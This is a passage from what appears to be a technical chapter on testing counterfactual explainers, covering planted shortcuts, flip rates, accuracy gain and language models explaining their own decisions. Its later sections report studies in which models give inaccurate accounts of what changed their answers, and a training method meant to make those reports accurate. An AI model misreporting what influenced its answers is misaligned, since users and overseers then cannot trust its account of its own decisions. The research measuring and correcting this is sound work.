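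Single-feature edits can be summed up over a whole set of images. Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, define two scores for an attribute $A$ that an image either has (1) or lacks (0), and a classifier whose output is positive (1) or negative (0):

$$\text{NEC} = P\bigl(f(x_{A \leftarrow 0}) = 0 \mid A = 1,\, f(x) = 1\bigr) \qquad \text{SUF} = P\bigl(f(x_{A \leftarrow 1}) = 1 \mid A = 0,\, f(x) = 0\bigr)$$

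Necessity is the share of positive images with the attribute that turn negative when an edit removes it. Sufficiency is the share of negative images without the attribute that turn positive when an edit adds it. Both are flip rates for edits that are supposed to change only one attribute.

Together they distinguish the three scanner classifiers, which Shapley values could not fully do. Suppose the four combinations of weak or strong tint and small or large lesion are equally common, and "diseased" is the positive output.

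| "Diseased" requires | Necessity of tint | Sufficiency of tint |
|---|---|---|
| High tint | 100% | 100% |
| High tint or large lesion | 50% | 100% |
| High tint and large lesion | 100% | 50% |

The scores depend on the images as well as on the classifier. If 95 of every 100 images with a strong tint also have a large lesion, the necessity of tint for the second classifier falls to 5%, because in those 95 the lesion alone is enough for the same prediction. A shortcut that usually appears with the real feature can therefore have a very low necessity score. An auditor needs both scores, because adding the tint alone would still change the prediction for every healthy image that lacks it.

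*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) instead uses "necessary" and "sufficient" to describe the feature values that maintain the current prediction. A feature's current value is necessary if changing that feature alone can flip the prediction, and sufficient if no change to the other features can flip it. So if a value is necessary for the old prediction, some change to it is sufficient for the new one.

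Alipour and colleagues applied their scores to a classifier trained on celebrity portraits to predict whether people had labelled a face attractive. They took 200 generated faces and raised or lowered one of six attributes by shifting each face's latent code with a small network. Adding heavy makeup and making a face younger scored highest for sufficiency in turning a negative prediction positive. Adding baldness or a moustache most often turned a positive prediction negative.

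To check the method, they also explained a logistic regression whose weights they could read. The attributes with negative weights (male, moustache and bald) had high necessity scores for being left unchanged, and the two with high positive weights (youth and heavy makeup) had the highest sufficiency scores when increased. The scores broadly matched the weights in which attributes matter and in which direction.

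But the pictures show other attributes changing along with the intended one, and Alipour and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't effectively separate their effects. They also assumed, for simplicity, that the six attributes are independent, which is plainly untrue of makeup and sex in celebrity portraits. Part of the sufficiency credited to makeup may therefore come from the face also becoming younger or more feminine. Agreement with the logistic regression doesn't rule this out, because attributes that tend to occur together can have weights of the same sign. Measuring all six attributes again in each edited face, and counting only the faces in which the other five hadn't changed, would show how much of each score remains.

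## Testing explainers on classifiers whose relied-on feature is known

Alipour and colleagues could check their scores against a logistic regression because they could read its weights. Nobody can read a deep network that way, but experimenters can control what it learns. They plant an irrelevant but easily learned feature by building the training data so that it predicts the label. After confirming that the trained classifier relies on that feature, they check whether an explainer's counterfactuals change it. This is the strongest available test of an explainer, because the experimenters know beforehand which feature the counterfactuals should change.

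### Three datasets with a planted feature

In 2025, Bender and colleagues tested explainers on three such datasets. In Square, the label is the brightness of a small square, and the background's brightness predicts that label. The background covers many more pixels than the square and stays in place while the square moves, so a network learns its brightness more easily. The difference in size also exposes explainers biased toward changing few pixels, because they tend to edit the small square even though the classifier uses the background.

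The second dataset consists of celebrity portraits with a small copyright tag planted in the bottom right corner. The tag correlates with smiling, and the experimenters know which pixels it covers. They trained two classifiers on these portraits, a convolutional network (ResNet-18) and a vision transformer (ViT-16B).

Camelyon17 contains microscope images of tissue with and without cancer. Bender and colleagues took all the malignant samples from one hospital and all the benign ones from another. The two hospitals' images have different colour casts, so colour predicts the diagnosis perfectly, much like the scanner's tint in the earlier example.

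### Confirming what the classifier learned

A classifier trained on data with a planted correlation may not use it. The usual check is a test set in which every combination of label and planted feature is equally common. A classifier that relied entirely on the planted feature would be right only when the feature agreed with the label, so its accuracy would be 50%.

Delzer and Bender ran this check on classifiers trained on 800 images each. The planted feature agreed with the label in 98% of the images, so each rare combination had eight training images. They also used an unaltered medical dataset, Follicles, in which the size of an ovarian follicle correlates with its stage of growth but is not a valid sign of it.

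| Label | Shortcut | Average accuracy over the four combinations | Accuracy on the worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of the square | Background brightness | 51.1% | 1.8% |
| Smiling | Opacity of a watermark | 51.3% | 7.3% |
| Cancer | Hospital's colour cast | 55.3% | 9.2% |
| Blond hair | Sex | 72.7% | 38.2% |
| Follicle growth | Follicle size (natural) | 72.5% | 48.1% |

The first three classifiers relied almost entirely on the shortcut. The blond-hair classifier must also have used the hair, so a counterfactual that changes hair colour would not be a mistake. Delzer and Bender could check the squares classifier more directly by generating pictures with every combination of the two brightnesses and plotting its output. They found that the square had almost no effect on the output.

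The experimenters may still not know everything a classifier relies on. When Delzer and Bender grouped images by which parts had influenced the classifier, some of the groups reflected shortcuts that nobody had planted. A few tissue images had a black bar across them, and by chance all of these were benign. In the blond-hair portraits, the groups often followed the colour of the background. A counterfactual that changed the background colour would look like an error by the explainer but could be faithful to the classifier.

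### The dominant rate

Bender and colleagues measure whether an explainer changes the right feature with the dominant rate. It applies when a classifier has two candidate features and one of them, the dominant feature, has more influence:

$$\text{DR} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}}}{R_{\text{true}}}$$

Bender and colleagues (2026) define the two rates. $R_{\text{true}}$ is the share of images with conflicting features on which the prediction follows the dominant feature. $R_{\text{actual}}$ is the share of counterfactuals in which the dominant feature changes at least as much as the other. Suppose a classifier follows the background in 90% of conflicts, and an explainer changes the background at least as much as the square in 45% of its counterfactuals. The dominant rate is $R_{\text{actual}}/R_{\text{true}} = 0.45/0.90$, or 50%. Dividing by $R_{\text{true}}$ accounts for the classifier sometimes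 following the other feature.

The ratio can exceed 100% if the explainer favours the dominant feature even more than the classifier does. The 2026 version, called unbiasedness, penalises this by taking the smaller of the ratio and its inverse, so 103.9% becomes 96.2%.

Both versions check only which feature changed more. In the scanner example, an edit that raised the tint by 0.6 and the lesion size by 0.4 would get a perfect score, although the classifier doesn't use the lesion.

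### The accuracy gain

The accuracy gain measures whether the counterfactuals are good enough to repair the classifier. The explainer first makes counterfactuals for the training images. A teacher then looks at each one that flipped the prediction and decides whether the true class has changed as well. In most of the experiments, the teacher is a second classifier trained on data without the planted correlation. If it decides that the true class has changed, the procedure discards the counterfactual. Otherwise the edit has exposed a shortcut, and the edited image joins the training data with its original label. The experimenters retrain the classifier on the enlarged set and measure its accuracy on balanced test data:

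$$\text{Gain} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{after}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{before}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{before}}}$$

The gain is the share of the original errors that retraining removed. A rise in accuracy from 55% to 80% is a gain of 56%, and a negative gain means the classifier got worse.

The scanner example shows why whole-input edits do badly. Raising only the tint leaves the lesion small, so the teacher still labels the image healthy. The image joins the training data as a healthy scan with a strong tint, the kind of example the classifier lacked. Raising everything also enlarges the lesion, so the teacher labels the image diseased and the procedure discards it. A stored picture of a diseased patient is discarded for the same reason. An explainer that returned only such images would have a flip rate of 100% and a gain of zero.

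The gain is less strict about needless changes that don't alter the true class. The edit that raised the tint, shrank the lesion and darkened the picture would pass the teacher and help repair the classifier, but it would still mislead a viewer about brightness.

### How far flip rate and gain diverge

The table gives the 2025 results for four explainers, including the researchers' own, SCE. The second column of figures is the share of inputs whose prediction flipped on both the original classifier and an imitation of it, calculated from the published flip rates and non-adversarial rates.

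| Classifier | Explainer | Flip rate | Flipped on both | Dominant rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, ResNet-18 | DiME | 93.0% | 41% | 2.1% | −3.8% |
| | FastDiME | 77.5% | 47% | 64.5% | 16.3% |
| | ACE | 56.5% | 16% | 12.8% | 7.0% |
| | SCE | 53.0% | 53% | 64.8% | 22.0% |
| Tagged faces, ResNet-18 | SCE | 94.0% | 94% | 81.7% | 69.6% |
| | DiME | 88.5% | 11% | 74.7% | 3.0% |
| | FastDiME | 57.5% | 9% | 86.6% | 8.25% |
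| | ACE | 34.0% | 19% | 70.0% | 37.8% |
| Tagged faces, ViT-16B | DiME | 90.0% | 14% | 87.5% | −0.4% |
| | FastDiME | 75.0% | 8% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| | SCE | 66.5% | 42% | 100% | 30.9% |
| | ACE | 59.0% | 32% | 100% | 16.0% |
| Square, ResNet-18 | SCE | 100% | 96% | 103.9% | 93.4% |
| | DiME | 31.9% | 9% | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| | FastDiME | 24.0% | 9% | 7.4% | −3.3% |
| | ACE | 3.4% | 3% | 36.7% | 0.0% |

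On the tissue images, DiME had the highest flip rate of the four explainers, but retraining with it made the classifier slightly worse. SCE had the lowest flip rate and the highest gain. DiME's dominant rate of 2.1% suggests that its edits almost never concentrated on the feature the classifier mostly used. On the tagged faces, DiME's dominant rate was 74.7%, yet its gain was only 3.0%. Few of those flips carried over to the imitation, so even edits that mainly change the right feature can be too faint or too specific to one network to be useful.

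Flip rate and gain agree on Square, where SCE had by far the highest value of both. Bender and colleagues say the other explainers got stuck on plateaus or in local minima of the classifier. But even on Square, when they removed the part of SCE that keeps edits sparse, its dominant rate fell to 25.8% and its gain fell from 93.4% to 68.7%, even though it still flipped 100% of predictions.

The rank correlation between flip rate and gain is −0.8 on the tissue images, 0.2 and −0.8 on the two face classifiers, and 0.8 on Square. The rank correlation between the share flipped on both classifiers and gain is 0.8 in all four cases. These values are rough because each case has only four explainers, and SCE, which has the highest gain every time, uses an imitation of the classifier in its search. Still, the share flipped on both classifiers was a much better guide to usefulness than the plain flip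 rate.

### Later gain results

In October 2026, Bender and colleagues published gains for six explainers, including DiDAE, which edits one component at a time. Each cell gives the non-adversarial flip rate, which counts only flips that carry over to an imitation of the classifier, followed by the gain.

| Explainer | Square | Blond hair | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiDAE | 81.9% / 77.0% | 58.9% / 35.5% | 58.3% / 35.0% |
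| SCE | 92.1% / 90.6% | 96.5% / 23.4% | 43.0% / 22.2% |
| DiME | 8.0% / 69.1% | 19.5% / 16.0% | 49.5% / −3.9% |
| FastDiME | 6.9% / 66.3% | 8.4% / 13.1% | 34.6% / 15.3% |
| ACE | 1.2% / 38.8% | 25.0% / 7.1% | 19.0% / 7.4% |
| DAE | 0.0% / 0.0% | 53.6% / 5.0% | 41.8% / 12.5% |

Even the stricter flip rate is misleading on blond hair, where SCE flipped far more predictions than DiDAE but removed fewer errors. DAE, which changes hair and sex together, had a gain of only 5.0%. This fits how the gain works, because a teacher who sees that the hair has changed will discard the edit.

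DiME's gain on Square was 9.3% in 2025 and 69.1% in 2026, although in 2026 it produced a flip that carried over for only 8.0% of the images. Bender and colleagues point out that a few reasonable counterfactuals can be enough to repair a classifier on a simple dataset. The classifiers were also trained differently in the two experiments. We can therefore learn little about an explainer from its gain unless the other explainers went through the same experiment.

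Gains also vary between repeated runs. Over four runs, the standard deviation was 38.8 points for ACE on Square, 22.2 for DAE on the tissue images and 10.0 for DiDAE on the same images. DiME, ACE and SCE had only one run each on the real images because they take days of computing. The 2025 gap between SCE and FastDiME on the tissue images, 22.0% against 16.3%, could easily be chance. The 26-point gap between SCE and DiME is harder to attribute to chance, and the 2026 figures agree with it closely, but one run per method is weak evidence.

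Delzer and Bender's reproducibility study, also from 2026, uses only SCE, so it tests the repair procedure but not the ranking of explainers. It shares an author with the original work. The table gives average accuracy over the four combinations before and after retraining, and the gain calculated from those averages. In the "one-sided" version, the planted feature is evenly split within one class and almost absent from the other.

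| Dataset | Standard version | One-sided version |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1% → 94.5% (gain 89%) | 68.1% → 91.5% (gain 73%) |
| Smiling | 51.3% → 79.6% (gain 58%) | 59.4% → 86.6% (gain 67%) |
| Blond hair | 72.7% → 79.1% (gain 23%) | 76.2% → 87.2% (gain 46%) |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3% → 78.7% (gain 52%) | 75.4% → 75.4% (gain 0%) |
| Follicles | 72.5% → 83.9% (gain 41%) | – |

Retraining on counterfactuals gave the best average accuracy in six of the nine cases and the second best in two more. It requires a teacher who knows the true class, whereas the four other repair methods require labels marking which images contain the shortcut. Retraining failed on the one-sided tissue images, where accuracy on the worst combination fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The Follicles result matters most for practice because nobody planted that shortcut.

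### The same explainer on two classifiers

Planted features also allow a control test, in which the experimenter runs one explainer on the same images for two classifiers that rely on different features. If the edited images are the same for both, they do not describe either classifier. An explainer that returns a stored prototype fails this test, as does a cycle-GAN trained without the classifier.

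Kumar et al. ran a version of this test on chest X-rays. In one dataset, they drew a black dot in the centre of most of the pneumonia images and few of the healthy ones. The other dataset had a real artefact, a medical device such as a pacemaker, which appeared in most images of patients with fluid around the lung but not in most images of healthy people. They trained an ordinary classifier and a debiased one on each dataset. The debiasing method treats images with and without the artefact as separate groups, so that rare combinations of artefact and diagnosis count for more. The debiased classifiers did better on those combinations, which confirms that the two kinds of classifier relied on the artefact to different degrees.

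To score the counterfactuals, they trained a separate detector $d$ to recognise the artefact and measured how much its output changed between the original and the edit:

$$\text{SCLS} = |d(x) - d(x')|$$

| Measure | Dot, ordinary | Dot, debiased | Devices, ordinary | Devices, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural similarity to the original | 98.03 | 98.44 | 98.21 | 98.36 |
| Average pixel change | 7.68 | 7.86 | 4.93 | 5.68 |
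| Change in the classifier's score | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Change in the artefact (SCLS) | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.22 |

The counterfactuals for the two kinds of classifier score nearly the same on the first three measures and differ only on the last. The edits removed the dot or the pacemaker for the ordinary classifiers, but left it in place and changed the lungs for the debiased ones. This is good evidence that the counterfactuals depended on the classifier, especially because the generator also learns to imitate typical healthy scans, which mostly have no dot.

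Kumar et al. treat a high SCLS as a bad result, which it is for the classifier. For the explainer, a high score is correct if the classifier uses the artefact and an error otherwise. Experimenters can therefore use SCLS to judge an explainer only when they already know whether the classifier uses the artefact.

They also trained a new generator for each classifier. Although the training procedure was the same, some of the difference between the classifiers' pictures could come from the training itself. Training the generator twice for the same classifier would show how much the pictures vary from one run to the next. The difference between classifiers should be clearly larger than that.

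### Classifiers with random weights

A more drastic control replaces the classifier's learned weights with random ones. An explanation that stays the same can't depend on what the classifier learned. Researchers have mostly applied this test to attribution maps, randomising a network layer by layer from the output end and comparing the resulting maps with the originals. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons not to rank methods by the result.

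First, pure noise passes. The usual comparison is structural similarity, which includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a small patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. Two unrelated noise patterns have a covariance of zero, so the factor is close to zero and the maps count as very different. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would get an excellent score.

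The second reason is that randomising the upper layers leaves part of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake or grass, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map should mark the patch as irrelevant both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues saw this in the image network VGG-16 after they randomised everything above its twelfth layer. In ResNet-34, which has connections that skip layers, the scores for the 1,000 classes were still clearly correlated with the original scores after they randomised a single layer. Some methods that did badly on the randomisation test did much better than those that seemed to do best on it when the researchers blurred the supposedly important regions and checked how the prediction changed.

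The first problem also applies to counterfactuals. An explainer that returned only adversarial patterns specific to one network's weights would give different pictures for any two classifiers, trained or random, so it would pass both control tests even though a viewer would learn nothing from the pictures. The second problem is a reason to randomise all the weights, or to compare two trained classifiers whose difference is known. Failing either control is serious, but passing shows only that the classifier had some influence on the picture.

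### Simple features, the judge and the teacher

Planted features are usually simpler than natural ones. A bright background or a watermark is easy for a network to learn and easy for an explainer to change. Sex in a portrait affects the beard, hairstyle, chin and many other features. In Delzer and Bender's standard datasets, the gain was 89% for background brightness and 23% for sex. The ranking of explainers also changes. SCE separates features by location, which suits Square. It beat DiDAE on Square but not on blond hair.

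Experimenters can create shortcuts closer to natural ones by selecting real photographs instead of altering them. Bender and colleagues did this with the fireboats and lifeboats from the previous section, which a simple classifier could tell apart with at least 99.6% accuracy. They used the water-jet component of their dictionary to select training photographs, keeping only fireboats with a visible jet of water and lifeboats without one. A classifier trained on the remaining 1,406 photographs was 93.4% accurate on pictures without a jet and 98.8% accurate on pictures with one. DiDAE's search ranked the jet first, and retraining raised the two accuracies to 98.1% and 99.3%. The test was still easier than a real audit, because the search could return the same component that was used to select the photographs. An auditor could run a similar test by planting a shortcut in their own data, training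 a copy of the classifier on that data, and checking whether the explainer finds the shortcut.

The dominant rate also depends on the judge that measures the features in the edited picture. On Square, the judge in the 2026 paper computes both brightnesses from the pixels, so it is exact. On portraits and tissue, the judge is another trained network, which somewhat favours DiDAE on the portraits because of their shared annotations. Scores can change greatly between judges. On the tissue images, ACE had a dominant rate of 12.8% in 2025 and an unbiasedness of 93.9% in 2026, while its gain only rose from 7.0% to 7.4%. The new formula can't explain this, since it leaves any ratio below 100% unchanged. The change must come from the judge, the choice of dominant feature or the retrained classifier, so an auditor should not rely on either figure alone.

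The gain doesn't require that judge, but it depends on the teacher. The simulated teacher is a classifier free of the shortcut. An auditor wouldn't have one, or there would be no need to repair the first classifier. Bender and colleagues also tried a less laborious arrangement, in which a person looked at a collage of edits for each direction and gave one verdict on the whole collage. On Square, the gain hardly changed, at 80.1% against 79.2%. On blond hair it fell from 32.7% to 20.9%, because the directions were less cleanly separated and one verdict accepted or rejected a whole group. The classifier under repair matters even more. With the original teacher, replacing the ResNet-18 with a simple classifier on top of a pretrained network raised the gain on blond hair to 70.6%. Bender and colleagues call the gain coarse and dependent on the teacher, and propose a blinded study in which people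 judge unfiltered counterfactuals from every explainer.

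## Edited text and language models' accounts of their own decisions

Researchers who work on text call the flip rate the label flip rate, where the labels are classes such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review. Edits to text are easier to separate into individual changes than edits to photographs, because anyone can restore the original words one at a time. Calculating the label flip rate doesn't require this step, so very different edits can have the same rate.

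### Three ways to flip a film review

Suppose a classifier labels a review positive if the last sentence says that the reviewer stayed to the end, or if the word "brilliantly" appears anywhere. It labels every other review negative, including this one: "The plot is thin. The acting is wooden. I left early." Each of these edits changes the label to positive:

| Edit | Edited review |
|---|---|
| Every sentence rewritten | The story grips from the start. The cast is superb. I stayed to the end. |
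| One loaded word inserted | The plot is thin. The acting is brilliantly wooden. I left early. |
| Last sentence changed | The plot is thin. The acting is wooden. I stayed to the end. |

The first edit shows only that the classifier labels a favourable review positive, as almost any working classifier would. A reader would probably attribute the changed label to the story and the cast, which this classifier does not use. The label stays positive when the first two sentences are restored, which shows that the reader would be wrong.

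The second edit changed only one word, so that word was enough to flip the label of this review. This holds even though the edited review still pans the film and a reader might dismiss it as an adversarial example. An auditor can test whether the word is a general shortcut by inserting it into other negative reviews.

The third edit shows that the last sentence was enough to change the prediction, even with both complaints left in place. It doesn't show whether the classifier responds to the reviewer's enjoyment or only to the statement about staying. Testing the classifier on "I stayed to the end because the doors were locked" would settle that. The edit also doesn't show the effect of "brilliantly", so an explainer that stops at its first successful edit can miss the shortcut.

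### An editing loop that stops at the first flip

Most recent explainers for text use a language model, a network trained to produce text, to write the edits. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) presents one called iFlip. The language model edits the text towards a target label, and iFlip returns the edited text if the classifier gives it that label. Otherwise the language model tries again with feedback on the failed edit, for up to five more rounds. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence in its prediction, a list of the words that most influenced the prediction, or the language model's own written criticism of the edit.

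The loop accepts only the target label, but the published formula for the label flip rate counts any change of label.

Wang and colleagues also score similarity and fluency. Similarity compares numerical codes that another network assigns to the two texts, and identical codes score 1. Fluency is measured by perplexity, which is how unpredictable an older language model, GPT-2, finds the edited text:

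$$\text{PPL}(x') = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\Bigr)$$

Here $t_1, \dots, t_n$ are the words or word fragments of the edited text, and $p$ is the probability GPT-2 assigns to each one given those before it. A perplexity of 35 corresponds to a choice among 35 equally likely continuations at each step, so lower perplexity means more fluent text.

The results below are for film reviews and for news articles sorted into four topics. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the edits. FIZLE prompts the model once for an edit. CGG also prompts it once, but lists the most influential words. Causal What-Ifs has the model revise its own edits without feedback from the classifier.

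| Explainer | Reviews: flip rate / similarity / perplexity | News: flip rate / similarity / perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| FIZLE | 92.4% / 0.868 / 34.9 | 41.6% / 0.707 / 56.6 |
| CGG | 88.7% / 0.869 / 52.8 | 52.6% / 0.694 / 122.4 |
| Causal What-Ifs | 92.2% / 0.788 / 31.9 | 63.6% / 0.461 / 43.6 |
| iFlip, written criticism | 99.6% / 0.895 / 36.9 | 90.0% / 0.527 / 63.9 |
| iFlip, all three kinds of feedback | 100% / 0.896 / 34.5 | 97.5% / 0.460 / 66.3 |

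On reviews, iFlip flipped more labels than the other methods and stayed slightly closer to the original text. On news, it more than doubled FIZLE's flip rate, but similarity to the original fell from 0.707 to 0.460, which means many of those flips came from much heavier rewriting.

Wang and colleagues also varied the feedback, using a smaller language model with 7 billion parameters. In the task shown in the last column, the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the explainer edits the first sentence.

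| Procedure | Reviews | News | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request (FIZLE) | 58.5% | 30.8% | 30.5% |
| Loop without feedback | 96.4% | 74.2% | 50.8% |
| Loop with randomly chosen words | 97.0% | 79.4% | 67.2% |
| Loop with the least influential words | 97.0% | 77.0% | 61.2% |
| Loop with the most influential words | 96.8% | 80.2% | 58.7% |

Most of the gain on reviews and news came from trying again and stopping at the first success. Random words worked about as well as the words ranked most influential, and better on the sentence pairs. Wang and colleagues suggest that language models often rephrase entire sentences instead of changing only the listed words. Averaged over several ranking methods, the words ranked most influential still had a small advantage, with a flip rate about 1% higher and 11% fewer edits. Even so, the final edit is weak evidence of which words the classifier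 used.

The loop also selects edits that suit one particular classifier. On news, iFlip with confidence feedback flipped 78.4% of labels against CGG's 51.0%, but this lead disappeared on a second classifier trained for the same task, where the rates were 55.2% and 56.0%. On reviews, iFlip with written criticism kept much more of its lead on the second classifier, with 93.1% against CGG's 89.1%.

### Language models that edit their own inputs

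A language model can also be the classifier. A user might ask it whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, then ask how the house would have to differ for the answer to change. Because the same network classifies and explains, one might expect it to locate its own decision boundary accurately. Researchers check this by giving the edited input back to the model and seeing whether its answer changes.

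The result can depend on whether the earlier conversation is still in the model's context. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, ran the check with and without that conversation on seven models. In one example, a model had solved a school maths problem about a box of sweets, and they asked it to revise the problem so that its answer would become 25. It changed one weight from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. When given the revised problem without the earlier conversation, it answered 26.

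| Model, on maths problems | Target answer reached in a new conversation | Reached with the earlier conversation in view |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small, 24 billion parameters | 0% | 86% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 6% | 85% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 13% | 61% |

The earlier conversation contains the target answer, so a model can repeat it without solving the revised problem. A validity check therefore needs a new conversation. Including the earlier conversation doesn't always raise the score, though. For a DeepSeek model on film reviews, validity fell from 92% to 54% when the earlier conversation was included.

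In new conversations, validity on film reviews ranged from 42% to 99%. The valid edits had an average edit distance of 42% to 80% of the text's length. These reviews are single sentences, so a few changed words make up a large share, but many of the flips still came from substantial rewriting. The reported percentages also leave out missing answers. A smaller Gemma model returned a usable edit for only 16% of a set of decision scenarios, and the paper gives its validity there as 37%. The 37% must be a share of the edits returned, so the model produced valid edits for about 6% of all the scenarios.

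To find out how much larger than necessary such edits are, one has to know the smallest edit that would work. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, made this possible with three small datasets, each containing every combination of two to four features. The house-price data, for example, combine floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors in 1,600 ways. They put every combination to each of seven models as a sentence, which located the model's whole decision boundary. They could then find the nearest input $x^{*}$ with the other answer and compute the excess distance of an edit $x'$:

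$$\text{ED} = d(x, x') - d(x, x^{*})$$

The distance $d$ is scaled so that the two most distant inputs in a dataset are 1 apart. Mayne and colleagues first asked for any edit that would change the answer and then, in a separate conversation, for the smallest such edit. These are the results for OpenAI's o3, with excess distance averaged over valid edits only.

| Measure | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
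|---|---|---|---|
| Excess distance, any edit | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Excess distance, smallest edit | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Exactly the nearest input, any edit | 4.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Exactly the nearest input, smallest edit | 26.2% | 23.9% | 17.5% |

When any edit was allowed, all of o3's edits were valid. In 46% of the cases that required an expensive house, it returned the largest house in the data, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. This is close to returning a stored prototype and doesn't show whether the number of bathrooms affected the prediction.

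When o3 was asked for the smallest edit, only about 40% of its edits were valid. Across the seven models, average validity on the income data fell from 97% to 36%. The low excess distances in the second row cover only the minority of edits that were valid, and many of those were for inputs already close to the boundary. No model found the exact nearest input more than 32% of the time on any dataset.

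Mayne and colleagues tested several explanations for these failures. An unstable boundary wasn't the cause, since 91.4% of one model's invalid edits stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the question. Difficulty with the distance measure wasn't the cause either, at least for o3, which picked the closest of four candidates in all 1,000 trials. In 30 reasoning traces from a DeepSeek model, they found no explicit attempt by the model to predict its own answer to the edited input. The model often referred instead to the decision boundary of some external model. Instructing it to predict its own answers raised the share of valid edits only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

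The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones. Larger models appear to have higher flip rates. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models from two older families on film reviews and sentence pairs, and found that the flip rate was about 12 percentage points higher with each doubling in size.

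Kalyvas and colleagues call the flip rate "faithfulness", although a complete rewrite can flip a label without describing how the model decides. They also measure how many of the edits fall on passages that people had marked as evidence for the label:

$$\text{ESMP} = \frac{\text{edits inside marked passages}}{\text{all edits}}$$

Larger models scored higher on this too. Asking a model to name its reasons before editing raised the score and made the edits smaller, but lowered the flip rate. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that such edits look more convincing but don't reflect the model's decision any better. The score measures agreement with people, so inserting "brilliantly" into the film review would probably score zero, even though it reveals a word the classifier uses.

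### Training a model to report what changed its answer

A changed answer can also be used to decide whether a model should credit a piece of information. Suppose a user asks a question and adds, "I think the answer is Oslo." If the model answers Oslo, the user may want to know whether it would have done so without the suggestion. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, published in October 2026, test this by removing the suggestion and asking the question four more times. Let $c$ be the number of those four answers that match the suggestion:

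- The suggestion is influential if the model's answer with it matches and $c$ is 0 or 1.
- It is non-influential if the answer with it doesn't match, or if $c$ is 3 or 4.
- They leave a case unscored if the answer matches and $c$ is 2.

Every model had to end its response with a line naming any information its answer depended on, or "none". Zhou and colleagues score these lines by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of influential suggestions that the model names and the share of non-influential suggestions that it doesn't name. A model scores 0.50 if it always names the suggestion, never names it or guesses at random.

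| Model, on 1,708 questions | Names influential suggestions | Names non-influential suggestions | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 6% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 68% | 10% | 0.79 |

The training method, CREDIT, starts with the model's own responses. It runs the removal test on each one and rewrites only the last line to match the result. If a suggestion influenced the answer, the new line names the suggestion and says that the model would not have given this answer without it. CREDIT then fine-tunes the model on these corrected responses. The training data covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI system.

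On a separate test set of 105 questions, training raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 0.49 to 0.86. When Zhou and colleagues shuffled the corrected lines among the examples, the score was only 0.50, so learning the format was not enough. Training the model to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning raised the balanced accuracy of the reasoning to 0.74, but that of the final line remained at 0.50.

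The figure of 0.86 is less impressive when compared with a simple rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it. This rule scores between 0.76 and 0.89, depending on the model and question set, because models seldom give the suggested wrong answer on their own. The test is harder when limited to answers that agree with the suggestion, where the rule scores 0.50. On these answers, training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.77. Annotators examined 50 of the remaining cases in which the model wrongly credited the suggestion, and in 48 of them it would have given the same answer anyway.

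Transfer to other sources was uneven. Balanced accuracy rose only from 0.62 to 0.63 for answers placed in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). Training on user suggestions alone lowered the score for tool outputs from 0.72 to 0.53.

Like the validity criterion, this method tests whether an edit, here removing the suggestion, changes the answer. For the suggestion to count as influential, the answer given with it present must also match it, much as a counterfactual may have to reach a target class. If a wrong suggestion leads the model to correct its own mistake, the suggestion therefore counts as non-influential even though the answer changes.

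Like restoring one feature at a time, the removal test can miss the influence of redundant information. If the user and a web search both give Oslo, and either alone would produce that answer, both count as non-influential. The prompts with several sources in these experiments always contained conflicting answers, so they don't show how often this would happen. Zhou and colleagues also caution that information can reinforce an answer without changing it. "Non-influential" therefore means only that removing the information made no measured difference, and the model may still have processed it internally.

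Four repetitions make the label more reliable than a single flip would, but they help least when the model is undecided. If it gives the suggested answer half the time on its own, $c$ has a 5/16 chance of being 0 or 1 and the same chance of being 3 or 4, so the label is random. Such cases seem to be rare, since 97% to 98% of labels stayed the same when Zhou and colleagues simulated new sets of four answers.

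### Counting pairs with two correct predictions

Researchers can also use the flip rate to test a classifier on pairs of inputs that people have prepared and labelled. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) does this for pictures with text printed on them. In one pair, the first input shows banknotes coming out of a machine, with the words "look like a million bucks". Neither the picture nor the phrase is harmful alone, but together they suggest counterfeiting. The second input has the same picture with a different phrase, and the combination is harmless. In a second dataset, the text stays the same and the picture changes.

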